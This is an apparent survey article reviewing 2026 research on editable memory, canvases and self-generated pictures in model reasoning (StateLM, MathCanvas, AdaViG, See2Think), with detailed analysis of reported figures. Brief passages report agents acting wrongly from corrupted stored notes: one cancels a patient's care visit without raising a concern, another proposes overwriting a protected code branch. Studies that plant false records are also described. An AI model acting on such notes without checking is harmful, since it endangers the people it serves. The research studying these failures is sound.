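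The JarvisX Team's *JarvisHub* (2026) uses this idea as the basis of a workspace for long creative projects, such as websites, slide decks and short films. Its canvas holds texts, images and videos as separate items. Each item has a permanent identifier, a record of how it was created, and a status that lets the model distinguish finished items from failed or unverified ones. Links between items have a type, such as "newer version of" or "generated from".

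The software also records each action, the state of the canvas before and after it, the feedback, and any repair. After feedback, the model can continue from an accepted item, repair a failed one without changing the rest, ask the user, or stop.

In the triangle example, a link from the drawing to the count would show the model that the 6 was based on the drawing with two inner lines. The model would still have to follow the link and notice that the count was out of date. The software checks whether an action is valid and allowed, but *JarvisHub* acknowledges that the software can't guarantee that the model's decisions make sense.

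In its demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produces the work and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro evaluates it, so the critic isn't the model that made the mistake. But the results are only one short film, one website and one slide deck, and they include no count of how many errors the system repaired or missed, or how often it had to return to a checkpoint.

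## Editable notes without pictures

A canvas gives a model both a record it can edit and a picture of that record. Text-only studies help separate the effects of the two. In one, a model deletes passages from its own context and keeps notes instead. In another, researchers change a single fact in a model's finished reasoning and check whether the model acts differently.

### Reading, noting and deleting

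Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, describe StateLM, a set of language models trained to manage their own context. An ordinary tool-using model has an append-only record. In StateLM, the next state of the record is

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, o_t)

where a_t is the model's action, o_t is the result, and F can remove earlier messages as well as add new ones. The canvas makes the same change, but here everything is text.

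Given a question about a long novel, the model works as follows:

1. It measures the text with `analyzeText` and makes it searchable with `buildIndex`.
2. It looks for relevant passages by keyword with `searchEngine`.
3. It loads one passage into its context with `readChunk`.
4. It writes the key facts into a notebook outside the context with `note` or `updateNote`.
5. It removes the passage with `deleteContext`, then removes the message in which it wrote the note.

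The model repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has enough information, then rereads its notes and answers the question. A short placeholder replaces each deleted message, but the passage stays in the index, so the model can load it again. The 14-billion-parameter version took about 19 to 23 rounds per question on average, including six to eight deletions.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on example runs from Claude Opus 4.1. Claude produced 3,374 runs, nearly all on questions about novels. The researchers kept the 2,264 in which Claude answered correctly, deleted passages in time and did all the necessary reading, and they trained the Qwen3 models to imitate these runs step by step. They then trained the two larger models on new questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one that was unfinished or badly formatted.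 They didn't grade the notes in either stage, so a run with a false note could still count as a success.

### How much of the gain comes from deleting

The table compares the plain 14-billion-parameter model with StateLM after both stages of training, in percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Average input in tokens | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA (questions about novels) | 119,000 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
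| ∞Bench (questions about long texts) | 189,000 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| LongMemEval (questions about past chats) | 115,000 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research by repeated searching) | 552,000 | 5.5 | 52.7 |

The plain model had a window of 128,000 tokens. StateLM had only 32,000 on the first three tests and 128,000 on the last.

Part of the gain comes from reaching text that the plain model never saw. On NovelQA, StateLM-14B led by 17 points when the evidence lay more than 128,000 tokens into the book, but by only 4 to 7 points when it came earlier. StateLM also benefited from training mostly on example questions about other NovelQA books. The 10-point gain on past chats is better evidence, because it was already present after the first stage of training, which used only questions about novels and other stories. On BrowseComp-Plus, the plain model could search too, so search alone doesn't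 explain the gap.

The results show that a model can benefit from an editable record without pictures. It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from deletion, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a model with the same training, search and notebook but no `deleteContext`.

The tools are of little use to a small model that hasn't been trained to use them. Given all the tools and detailed instructions but no training, Qwen3-14B correctly answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents, far fewer than when it simply read the text, and it often let its context overflow. The much larger Qwen3-235B could use the tools without special training, scoring 80.7% on NovelQA and 55.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. Current models are stronger and probably need the training even less.

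### A wrong note without its source

When a note is wrong, deleting the source passage removes the text that contradicts it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when the source is permanently deleted. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46. Kwon leads the model to accept that the nine pens cost $27 altogether, so it arrives at $55. Only a short note carries over to the next session, where the model receives a correction that names the faulty step but doesn't give the answer.

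The model can recalculate the total if the note lists the items and prices, but not if it records only the total. When the note gave only a wrong total of $55, four of the eight models repeated it and the other four declined to answer. When Kwon required a value in a fixed output field, the models that had declined gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time.

StateLM is in a better position because it can reload the passage, but a wrong note looks like any other, so it gives StateLM no reason to do so. The published example of `updateNote` has fields for a key, the content and a summary, but none for the passage the note came from. Adding the passage's number would make a note easier to check.

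*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked what happened to errors planted in the stored records of another model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 points compared with a control edit. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The model found no fault in two-thirds of these cases when it didn't know its answer was wrong.

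A missing note can hurt accuracy as much as a distorted one. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), distorting a note raised failures by 84 to 93 points, and removing it raised them by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it. The advantage of a missing note is that the model may detect the gap and look again or decline to answer.

Even that advantage disappears if other notes seem to supply the missing information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how GPT-4o-mini, an older model, deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update, leaving five. When asked about the user's cosmetics brand, the model confidently named one that the user's former roommate had recommended.

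### Keeping track of locked files

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied what a model does with facts in its own reasoning. Their task has three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The model issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked.

The first message shows which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not the new state. If `beta.log` starts unlocked and the job flips its lock twice, the file is unlocked again. The model can always work out the current state from the history, or use a turn to check it.

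When Qwen3-8B gave its command without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned first, the rate was 1.9%, even though the software removed the reasoning after each turn. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate only slightly more, to 1.4%. In episodes twice as long, keeping it helped more, cutting the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes could also cause errors. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked and the job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes stayed in the prompt, but in 10 when the prompt kept only the commands. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 21. In all 21, the job had locked or unlocked the same file before, and the model seems to have confused the two events. Labelling each announcement with its place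 in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun. A canvas system could number the entries in its action record in the same way.

### One altered fact in a finished plan

For the editing test, Mouseli and Moayedi made two versions of each of 114 situations, one with a log file locked and one with it unlocked. Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning for each version. The researchers then reversed the explicit statements about that file, so that "beta.log is locked" became "beta.log is unlocked", and left the rest alone. As a control, they only capitalized the word, which changes the tokens but not the meaning.

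To measure what the model took the state to be, they asked whether the file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(locked) − log p(unlocked)

The unit is the logit. Zero means that the answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds in favour of "locked" by about 2.7. These are the averages for the version in which the file was locked:

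| Reasoning | s in logits | Odds of "locked" to "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.8 | 6,600 to 1 |
| Control, in capitals | 8.3 | 4,000 to 1 |
| Lock statement reversed | 2.5 | 12 to 1 |

The edit made a large difference to this answer, but it changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. In the locked version, the model never moved the file after the edit. In the unlocked version, where 85 pieces of reasoning contained a statement to reverse, it moved the file 41 times instead of 42. A few other commands changed, for instance from listing the directory to checking the report.

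An example from the second model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, suggests why. After the edit, its reasoning listed `alpha.log` as "unlocked (don't touch)", which included the new fact but kept the instruction based on the old one. The model left the file alone and locked the report instead.

The edit also missed statements such as "it's unlocked" and sentences about several files at once. The odds still favoured "locked" by 12 to 1, so on average the edit weakened the old value without reversing it. An edit that caught every mention might have changed more actions.

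Replacing all of the reasoning did change the model's actions. When Qwen3-8B received reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. The facts, conclusions and plan in the replacement were consistent with each other. Changing one entry doesn't undo the conclusions the model has already drawn from it, and in this test the model's actions mostly followed the conclusions.

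### Editing before the plan

Mouseli and Moayedi point out that their edit tests how a model uses finished reasoning, not how it arrives at a plan. On a canvas, however, the model writes a new thought after each change, so an edit normally comes before the next plan.

Stored notes can completely change what a model does when it reads them before planning. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user let Claude Sonnet 4.6 delete some benchmark results without asking again, but the saved note recorded this as a general wish not to be asked for confirmation. The model later had to cancel a care visit at which a patient received eye drops that her son wasn't trained to give. It raised this problem in all ten attempts without the note, but cancelled the visit without comment in all ten attempts with it.

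*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of influence testable. It calls a record "decision-critical" if removing or changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the action the model proposes. In one example, a record wrongly describes a branch of a software project as unprotected, so the model proposes to overwrite the branch. When the record is corrected, the model submits its changes for review instead. Across 150 coding tasks with corrupted records, the ordinary agent acted correctly in 38.7% of cases. An agent that checked and repaired such records before acting reached 93.3%, though a separate safety check contributed to that score.

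Correcting an element on a canvas should therefore affect the next step if the model reasons again from the new state. Seeing the correct state may not be enough without that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of all the locks right before its command, without letting it reason. Over 400 prompts, it broke the rule 32 times, compared with 21 times without the table and 3 times with its own reasoning. The table made it check less and move more files, including some the table listed as locked.

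Mouseli and Moayedi's editing result applies most directly to conclusions that stay on the canvas. If a model adds the missing line to its triangle but leaves the old count of 6 beside it, the 6 plays the same role as "don't touch" in the edited reasoning. The model might recount the triangles or copy the 6. Neither study tested this, and Mouseli and Moayedi's two models were small and worked only with text.

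Deleting a faulty entry has the same limitation. As *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) notes, this doesn't remove the stored entries derived from it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes to delete those as well, using a record of which messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. The set to delete for a message m is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

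If a user asks the system to forget "I live in Paris", the system also removes later replies that would let someone infer the city. In a test with GPT-5 nano, the model still answered 98.5% of questions about facts it had merely been asked to forget. With the dependency record, it answered only 2.5% of them, and it still answered every question about the facts it was meant to keep.

The method works because Ohrimenko's system gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply. Canvas-of-Thought instead puts the whole action record into every prompt, so by this definition every edit depends on all earlier edits. Removing one mistake would mean removing everything the model did afterwards.

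## MathCanvas: pictures the model paints for itself

In *MathCanvas*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to paint pictures for itself while it solves maths problems, without writing code or calling tools. The pictures contain only pixels, so software can't search them for a wrong word or named element and change it, as it can with a wrong word in a text note. They released the work in October 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a large conference on language technology.

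### How text and painting alternate

MathCanvas builds on BAGEL, a unified model (a multimodal model that can also produce images). BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at a time. One part processes text and images and another generates images, both working from the same context.

The model first writes a passage about the problem. At the end of the passage it predicts one of two markers, one that ends the answer and one that starts a picture. If it starts a picture, the generating part begins with random noise and turns it into a diagram in 50 small steps, guided by the question, the original figure and the text so far. The diagram joins the context, and the model goes back to writing. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) sums up the painting step for models of this kind as

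v = Φ_K(z | x, t)

where x is the problem, t the text so far, z the noise, K the number of steps and v the finished picture. Different noise gives a different picture, even if x and t stay the same.

Despite its name, MathCanvas therefore has no canvas it can edit element by element. To correct one line, it has to repaint the whole diagram, which may change the rest. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which MathCanvas repainted a grid of 3 × 3 points as a 2 × 2 pattern with extra shapes. The faulty picture also stays in the context, as old figures do in Visual Sketchpad.

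### Drawing lessons, then worked solutions

Shi and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The first used 10 million captioned diagrams and 5.2 million editing examples, which show a diagram before and after changes such as an added line. Of the editing examples, 4.2 million come from only 128 competition problems. The language model from AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry, generated many ways to add lines to each problem, and software drew the valid ones in varied styles and orientations. For the other million, a program added points, lines and circles at random to simple figures. More than half of the captioned diagrams come from the editing examples.

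This stage changed only the generating part, so the model learned how to draw but not when to. The second stage trained the whole model on 219,000 worked solutions that alternate text with diagrams, taken from school textbooks, exams and websites, and the model also learned to choose between the two markers.

### What the 86% gain consists of

Shi and colleagues report "an 86% relative improvement over strong LMM baselines" (large multimodal models) on their own test of about 3,000 problems, which gives more weight to the later parts of a question. The 86% is the improvement over BAGEL, which scored 18.5 to their model's 34.4. But BAGEL had the second-lowest score of the 20 models they compared. Their model scored 5% higher than the best open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which scored 32.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.2 and GPT-5 scored 51.4.

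Two further versions of the model make it possible to split up the 15.9 points:

| Version | Weighted score | All parts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 18.5 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the text of the solutions only | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Full training, painting switched off | 31.9 | 19.7 |
| Full training, painting allowed | 34.4 | 21.9 |

Training on the text of the solutions accounts for 12.4 points, or 78% of the gain. Including pictures in the training adds 1.0 point, which is small enough to be chance, and drawing them while solving the problem adds another 2.5. The test also favours drawing, because Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 remove problems whose images played no role in the reasoning.

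Another result suggests that the first stage, which taught the model to draw, was necessary. A version that skipped it but was trained on the complete solutions, including pictures, scored 30.8, no better than the version trained on the text alone.

### The same reasoning with and without a picture

MathCanvas's pictures did harm almost as often as they helped, which an average gain of 2.5 points doesn't show. Gao and colleagues tested this on MathVision, a set of maths problems with figures. Each time the model started a picture, they let it continue from the same text once with the picture and once without. They call a picture helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. With MathCanvas, 27.1% of samples were helpful and 25.5% harmful.

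The net benefit is only 1.6 points, close to what Shi and colleagues found when they switched off painting. *Sketch, Don't Paint* sorts pictures using McNemar's test, which considers only the problems whose outcome changes and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. In 1,000 such samples, 271 outcomes would change for the better and 255 for the worse. This difference would not be significant, so the paper would label the pictures "decorative", even though more than half of the outcomes changed.

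The two shares probably overstate how often a picture matters. Gao and colleagues define the remaining cases as those where both versions are right, which leaves no category for problems where both are wrong, even though Shi and colleagues report that MathCanvas solves only 32.9% of MathVision. If the shares exclude problems where both versions are wrong, they correspond to about 12% and 11% of all samples. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model that samples its words can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the answer changes when they rerun the same reasoning with the same picture.

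They also ran each problem 16 times. In 40.5% of problems, at least one run had a helpful picture and another had a harmful one, and no problem had harmful pictures in all 16. They rightly conclude that the question alone doesn't determine whether a picture will do harm, but the question matters more than this suggests. If every run had the same 27.1% and 25.5% chances, about 98% of problems would show both effects. Even with the lower shares of 12% and 11%, 73% would. The actual figure is only 40.5%, so some problems lean towards help and others towards harm.

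### Attention to the new picture

Gao and colleagues explain the harm through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on its context. For each new token, the model gives every earlier item a weight, and the weights add up to one. In their main example, a problem from the WeMath benchmark, MathCanvas painted an irregular shape that didn't close. For 92% of the text tokens that followed, the model gave more weight to this picture than to the original figure. It reasoned from a false edge in its picture instead of the angle in the question, and got the answer wrong.

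The 92% comes from this one solution. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues average the attention over all samples from three benchmarks, WeMath, MathVista and MathVerse, and again find that the painted picture gets more weight than the original. These averages include pictures that helped and pictures that made no difference, so strong attention to a new picture seems to be normal for these models. It can explain how an error in a picture reaches the answer, but it doesn't show which pictures are harmful.

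*How and What to Imagine?* (2026) found the same pattern in a case where painting helped. It tested versions of BAGEL on questions that require combining several views of a scene. The painted picture received 55.3% of the attention to images in the original model, and 63.6% and 65.2% in two versions trained to paint. Those two versions did better than models that answered without painting. The study also hid the finished picture from the model just before it answered, a more direct test of whether the answer depends on the picture. For the version with the 65.2% share, hiding the picture had the largest effect on questions that a person could answer by lining up the two views.

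### Stopping a bad picture early

Attention is more useful while the picture is still forming. Gao and colleagues noticed that in harmful cases, the emerging picture draws little on either the text or the original figure and mostly on itself. Their method, AdaViG, measures this after 5 of the 50 steps and needs no further training. Let m(text) be the average share of attention that the unfinished picture gives to the preceding text, and m(figure) the share it gives to the original figure. The first measure, called generation intent, is

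I = m(text) / (m(text) + m(figure))

A low value suggests that the text contains no clear plan for the drawing. The second measure, visual fidelity (F), is the share of attention that goes to the figure in the form the model uses to understand images. The model also stores the figure in a second form, for generating images, which counts towards m(figure) but not F. A low F suggests that the picture is drifting from the original.

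AdaViG stops a picture only if both measures are low. For MathCanvas, the limits are 0.6 for I and 0.01 for F. Gao and colleagues chose these limits using 304 MathVision problems and kept them for all other benchmarks. A rule that stopped a picture when either measure was low removed 61% of the pictures and made the model less accurate than if it had kept them all.

One of their examples is a right triangle ABC with sides AB = 4, AC = 3 and BC = 5. The task is to place D on BC so that triangles ABD and ACD have equal perimeters, and to find the area of ABD. With BD = x, the model wrote

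4 + AD + x = 3 + AD + (5 − x)

and correctly found x = 2. It then started a picture with I = 0.42 and F = 0.007, both below the limits. AdaViG stopped it, and the model went on to the right answer: the whole triangle has an area of 6, and ABD has two fifths of that, or 12/5. When MathCanvas finished the picture instead, it wrote that AB and AC were equal, cited the diagram for a length of 4, and arrived at an area of 4√3. That is larger than the whole triangle.

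The scores on three benchmarks show how much depends on choosing the right pictures:

| Pictures | MathVista (geometry) | WeMath | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all | 76.9 | 34.1 | 42.7 |
| Keep all | 77.9 | 35.3 | 42.3 |
| AdaViG | 81.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 |

Keeping all pictures is hardly better than stopping all of them, and on DynaMath it is slightly worse. AdaViG beats both on every benchmark. Randomly stopping pictures at the same rate as AdaViG scored only 77.2 on MathVista and 42.8 on DynaMath.

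The largest gain was 5.7 points, on DynaMath. AdaViG stopped 83% of the pictures there, each after a tenth of the work, which saved 0.83 × 0.9 ≈ 75% of the computation for painting. The average time per problem fell from 13.2 seconds to 9.4. Across the study's five benchmarks, AdaViG saved MathCanvas 25% to 75% of the painting computation, and the average score rose from 47.1 to 50.5.

The DynaMath gain is hard to reconcile with the other figures. MathCanvas starts only about 0.3 pictures per problem on this benchmark. If AdaViG stops 83% of them, about 0.05 remain, so at most about one problem in 20 still has a picture. On the rest, AdaViG should do no better than stopping every picture. To beat that approach by 5.3 points overall, nearly every remaining picture would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Either one of the averages is wrong, or something besides the choice of pictures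 contributed to the gain. The MathVista gain is more plausible because the model paints about 1.2 pictures per problem there and AdaViG keeps most of them. But the MathVista scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 208, so that gain is only seven problems.

### Which tasks benefit

Mathematical diagrams may be an especially hard case, because a small error in a line can change the answer. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, compared more than 30 models on 3,000 problems of 30 kinds, from geometry and charts to optical illusions and puzzles. Models that could do both answered once directly and once after making a picture. The first number in each pair is the direct score, in percent:

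| Model | Multi-step spatial reasoning | Mazes | Sliding puzzles | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 26 → 25 | 2.1 → 28.1 | 0.9 → 19.5 | 35.8 → 36.1 |
| Show-o2 | 27 → 30 | 14.2 → 17.8 | 13.7 → 18.3 | 31.6 → 26.6 |
| ILLUME+ | 28 → 29 | 6.9 → 12.9 | 4.0 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 27.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 22 → 29 | 4.3 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 32.0 → 31.9 |
| OneCAT-3B | 32 → 39 | 8.4 → 7.4 | 11.2 → 3.1 | 31.2 → 28.8 |
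| Ovis-U1 | 12 → 27 | 13.4 → 0.3 | 33.4 → 0.7 | 32.2 → 24.2 |
| MIO | 21 → 32 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.7 → 19.0 |

Making a picture first lowered the overall score of six of the seven models. Wen and colleagues report consistent gains in spatial reasoning, mazes and sliding puzzles, three separately listed kinds of task in which a solver has to keep track of positions over several steps. The gains were consistent in spatial reasoning, where six models improved, but only four improved in mazes and three in sliding puzzles, one of them by 0.1 points. Ovis-U1 lost nearly all its correct answers in both mazes and sliding puzzles.

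Drawing often doesn't help on the tasks where models draw well. GPT-4o graded how well each picture showed what it was supposed to, on a scale from 1 to 5. BAGEL's pictures averaged 3.2 on perception tasks, but its accuracy on them fell from 40.0% to 37.3%. On puzzles and games, its pictures averaged 2.7, but its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 31.6%. Wen and colleagues suggest that in perception tasks the model can already see what it needs, so drawing a picture adds little.

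Other comparisons also find no general benefit. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested models on puzzles that require several steps of visual imagination and found that no kind of picture reliably beat reasoning in text. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) compared two unified models' answers with and without a generated picture and found that the models improved on different tasks.

Training can change the result considerably. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of BAGEL on about 24,000 examples, one with text, one with pictures and one with both. On mazes, the text version scored 49.2%, the picture version 85.5% and the combined version 86.7%. On bar charts, text alone did slightly better than the combination, 81.7% to 79.8%. The text explanations came from GPT-4.1 and may have been poor for mazes, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference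 there. But a path drawn on a maze adds information that the original image lacks, while a box around a bar only marks something already visible.

### Could the pictures be for training only?

Painting is slow, so it would be convenient if a model could learn from pictures and then do without them. Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, tried this with ThinkMorph. For each training problem, the model paints six pictures. A frozen copy of the model scores each picture v by how much more likely it makes the correct answer d:

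u(v) = log p(d | problem, v) − log p(d | problem)

The method keeps the picture with the highest score if it also scores higher than at least five of six pictures painted for other problems. A "teacher" copy of the model then receives the problem and the picture, while the "student" receives only the problem and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. After training, the student answers in text without painting, which saves about a minute per problem on Chen and Huang's hardware.

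They tested the trained model on 1,092 simple visual-search problems, such as naming the colour of a particular shape. It answered 99.0% correctly with the extra picture and 98.9% without it, whereas ThinkMorph had scored 45.9% and 39.7%. But the model had trained on these problems, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. A version trained only on mazes provides better evidence, because it had never seen these problems. It scored 92.9% with or without the picture. After training, the picture barely helped either model on questions this simple.

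The pictures may have contributed little to the improvement. On seven other benchmarks, all run without painting, the average score rose from 52.7 to 64.0. The student still reached 61.8 when the teacher saw random noise instead of a picture, and 60.7 when the teacher saw no extra image. The content of the pictures therefore accounts for at most 2.2 to 3.3 of the 11.3 points. Moreover, 64.0 is the best of 13 training runs, whose mean of 62.4 is 0.6 points above the noise result. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from teaching the model to finish its answers in text. With painting switched off, ThinkMorph often stopped where it would have started a picture, and on five benchmarks it gave a final answer to only 32% to 73% of the questions.

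On mazes, training on pictures falls short as a substitute for drawing them. SelfThinker scores 15.8% on the maze benchmark on which Gu and colleagues measured 86.7% with painting. The two studies graded answers differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of 71 points. MathCanvas also gained no more from pictures in training than from painting them, as the split of its 15.9-point gain shows. The evidence so far favours leaving out the pictures when the original image already shows everything the model needs, and painting them when the model has to keep track of something new, such as a path.

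Even then, the model has to learn to read what it paints. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) gave a model verified correct pictures for 500 spatial questions, as if it had painted them itself, and they didn't help. In an example from *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model plans a route through a maze, paints a different one that goes through walls, and then writes that the path reaches the goal without hitting any. Li and colleagues trained BAGEL on solutions in which a wrong picture replaced the original, followed by text that points out the error and either ignores the picture or requests a new one. After this and a second stage that rewarded accurate drawing, the average score on four kinds of puzzle rose from 25.4% to 71.0%. However, they report no score for a model trained on the same puzzles without the wrong pictures, so it's unclear how much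 of the gain comes from learning to notice errors.

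## See2Think: correct, missing and corrupted drawings compared

MathCanvas's pictures helped about as often as they harmed, so its average score is weak evidence of how closely the model follows them. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing wrong pictures to GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B and checking whether their answers changed. Newer models have replaced all four since the study was published in July 2026.

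### Problems that need the image

The test has 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Six categories use diagrams, in areas such as geometry, chemistry and spatial puzzles. Two have questions about the properties and positions of objects in computer-generated scenes. The other four involve real-world situations, such as deciding what a robot arm should do next. The problems come from older benchmarks, including RBench-V.

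A picture can't be essential to a problem that a model can solve from a description. To remove such problems, Yan and colleagues had one model write a detailed caption for each image. A second model then tried to answer the question five times from the caption alone, and they dropped the problem if it succeeded at least three times. This filter lets some through. If the second model has a 40% chance of success on each attempt, the problem survives with probability

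0.6⁵ + 5(0.4)(0.6⁴) + 10(0.4²)(0.6³) ≈ 0.68

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining problems can be solved without the image. They also removed the options from multiple-choice problems where possible, so that models couldn't answer by elimination. In the finished test, 1,073 problems have free-form answers and 127 keep a set of candidate answers.

### Four conditions

In the text condition, the model receives the image and writes a complete solution. In the other three conditions, it writes one step at a time and can request drawing actions, such as adding a line, highlight or label, or cropping the image, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

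The conditions differ in what the model gets back after it requests a drawing action. In the planned condition, the software never carries out the action, and the prompt warns the model not to treat its own request as evidence. In the shown condition, the software draws what the model asked for and returns the altered image. In the corrupted condition, an image editor returns a natural-looking picture in which it has changed something that matters for the answer, and the model is not told about the change.

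These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Text | Planned | Shown | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Of the four models, only o3 did best when it saw its drawings, and it beat its own result in the text condition by three answers out of 1,200. Gemini did best when it planned drawings that never appeared. All four models did worst with corrupted drawings.

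Across all four models, showing the drawings turned about 450 wrong answers right and about 500 right answers wrong compared with planning alone, a net loss of 48 out of 4,800. When about 940 outcomes change, chance alone typically produces an imbalance of about √940 ≈ 31, so this is weak evidence that the drawings did harm overall and poor evidence that they helped.

### GPT-5.5 on geometry

GPT-5.5 solved 81 of the 100 geometry problems in the text condition, 60 when it planned drawings, 46 when it was shown the drawings, and 55 when it was shown corrupted drawings.

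The prompt is a likely cause of GPT-5.5's drop from 81 to 60. Under it, the model can make only one deduction per step and must consider a drawing each time, which may break up an argument it would otherwise have finished. Bad pictures can't be the cause, because the model hadn't received any. Gemini's score fell less under the same instructions, from 84 to 77.

GPT-5.5's score fell by another 14 problems when it was shown the drawings. The drawings may have caused this drop, but the prompts differ here too. In the shown condition, the model has to request a drawing in its first step, while in the planned condition it doesn't have to request one at all. Requiring a drawing so early may produce useless ones, just as people often add a useless line to a figure when they have to draw before thinking about the problem.

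Oddly, corrupted pictures led to nine more correct answers than the intended ones. The difference could be chance. If 25 outcomes differed between the two conditions, they would have split 17 to 8, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in ten. But o3 and Qwen also solved three more geometry problems with corrupted pictures than with the intended ones, and Gemini solved only one fewer.

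The way the corrupted pictures were made may explain this result. The published instructions to the image editor include the problem and tell it to change a key area, but they don't include the drawing the model specified. The editor may have returned a nearly intact figure, without the misplaced line that the normal software would have added. If so, 46 and 55 are the scores for two kinds of faulty picture, and the "corrupted" kind was less distracting. This is a guess, and checking it would require inspecting each picture.

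GPT-5.5's scores on spatial puzzles follow the same pattern (69, 53, 41 and 45). Overall, GPT-5.5 gave 67 fewer correct answers in the shown condition than in the text condition, and these two categories account for 63 of them. Across the other ten categories combined, seeing its drawings made almost no difference.

### Swayed by a picture without gaining from it

Averaging the four models' scores separately for each type of problem gives a clearer picture of what corruption does:

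| Type of problem | Text | Planned | Shown | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams (600) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| Computer-generated scenes (200) | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world situations (400) | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

In the computer-generated scenes, the intended drawings did not change accuracy, but corrupted ones lowered it by 13.6 points. In one example, o3 counted two objects with the intended markers and five with the corrupted ones. The original image stays in the context, so the model could have compared the two pictures and detected the corruption.

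This is the study's best evidence that a model can depend on a picture without gaining from it. A correct marker adds little if the model could already identify the object, but a wrong one can replace a correct observation. A false element on a canvas could likewise do more harm than a correct one helps when the model can already identify what is in the scene.

Corrupting the drawings had almost no effect on accuracy for diagrams and real-world situations. Over the whole test, though, it changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of each model's answers, so the models weren't simply ignoring the drawings. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 624 problems but got only 28 fewer right. Most changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, with newly correct answers offsetting newly wrong ones.

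Those percentages probably exaggerate how much the models depend on the pictures. Yan and colleagues don't report how often an answer changes when the model solves the same problem again with the intended pictures, and a model that doesn't know the answer to an open question may well give a different wrong one each time. The loss in the computer-generated scenes is more reliable, because rerunning a test alone shouldn't lower the score by 13.6 points. But the editor may be better at altering coloured objects convincingly than geometric figures, so we can't conclude that the models rely on pictures less when working with diagrams.

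### Relevant, faithful, used

To find out where the drawings went wrong, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge all 4,800 runs from the shown condition. It picked the most important drawing step in each run and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 on three measures. Action relevance measures whether the requested drawing concerned something that mattered to the problem, render faithfulness whether the picture matched the request, and feedback uptake whether the later reasoning used what was in the picture.

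| Model | Relevance | Faithfulness | Uptake | Answers changed by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 52.0% |
| o3 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 54.2% |

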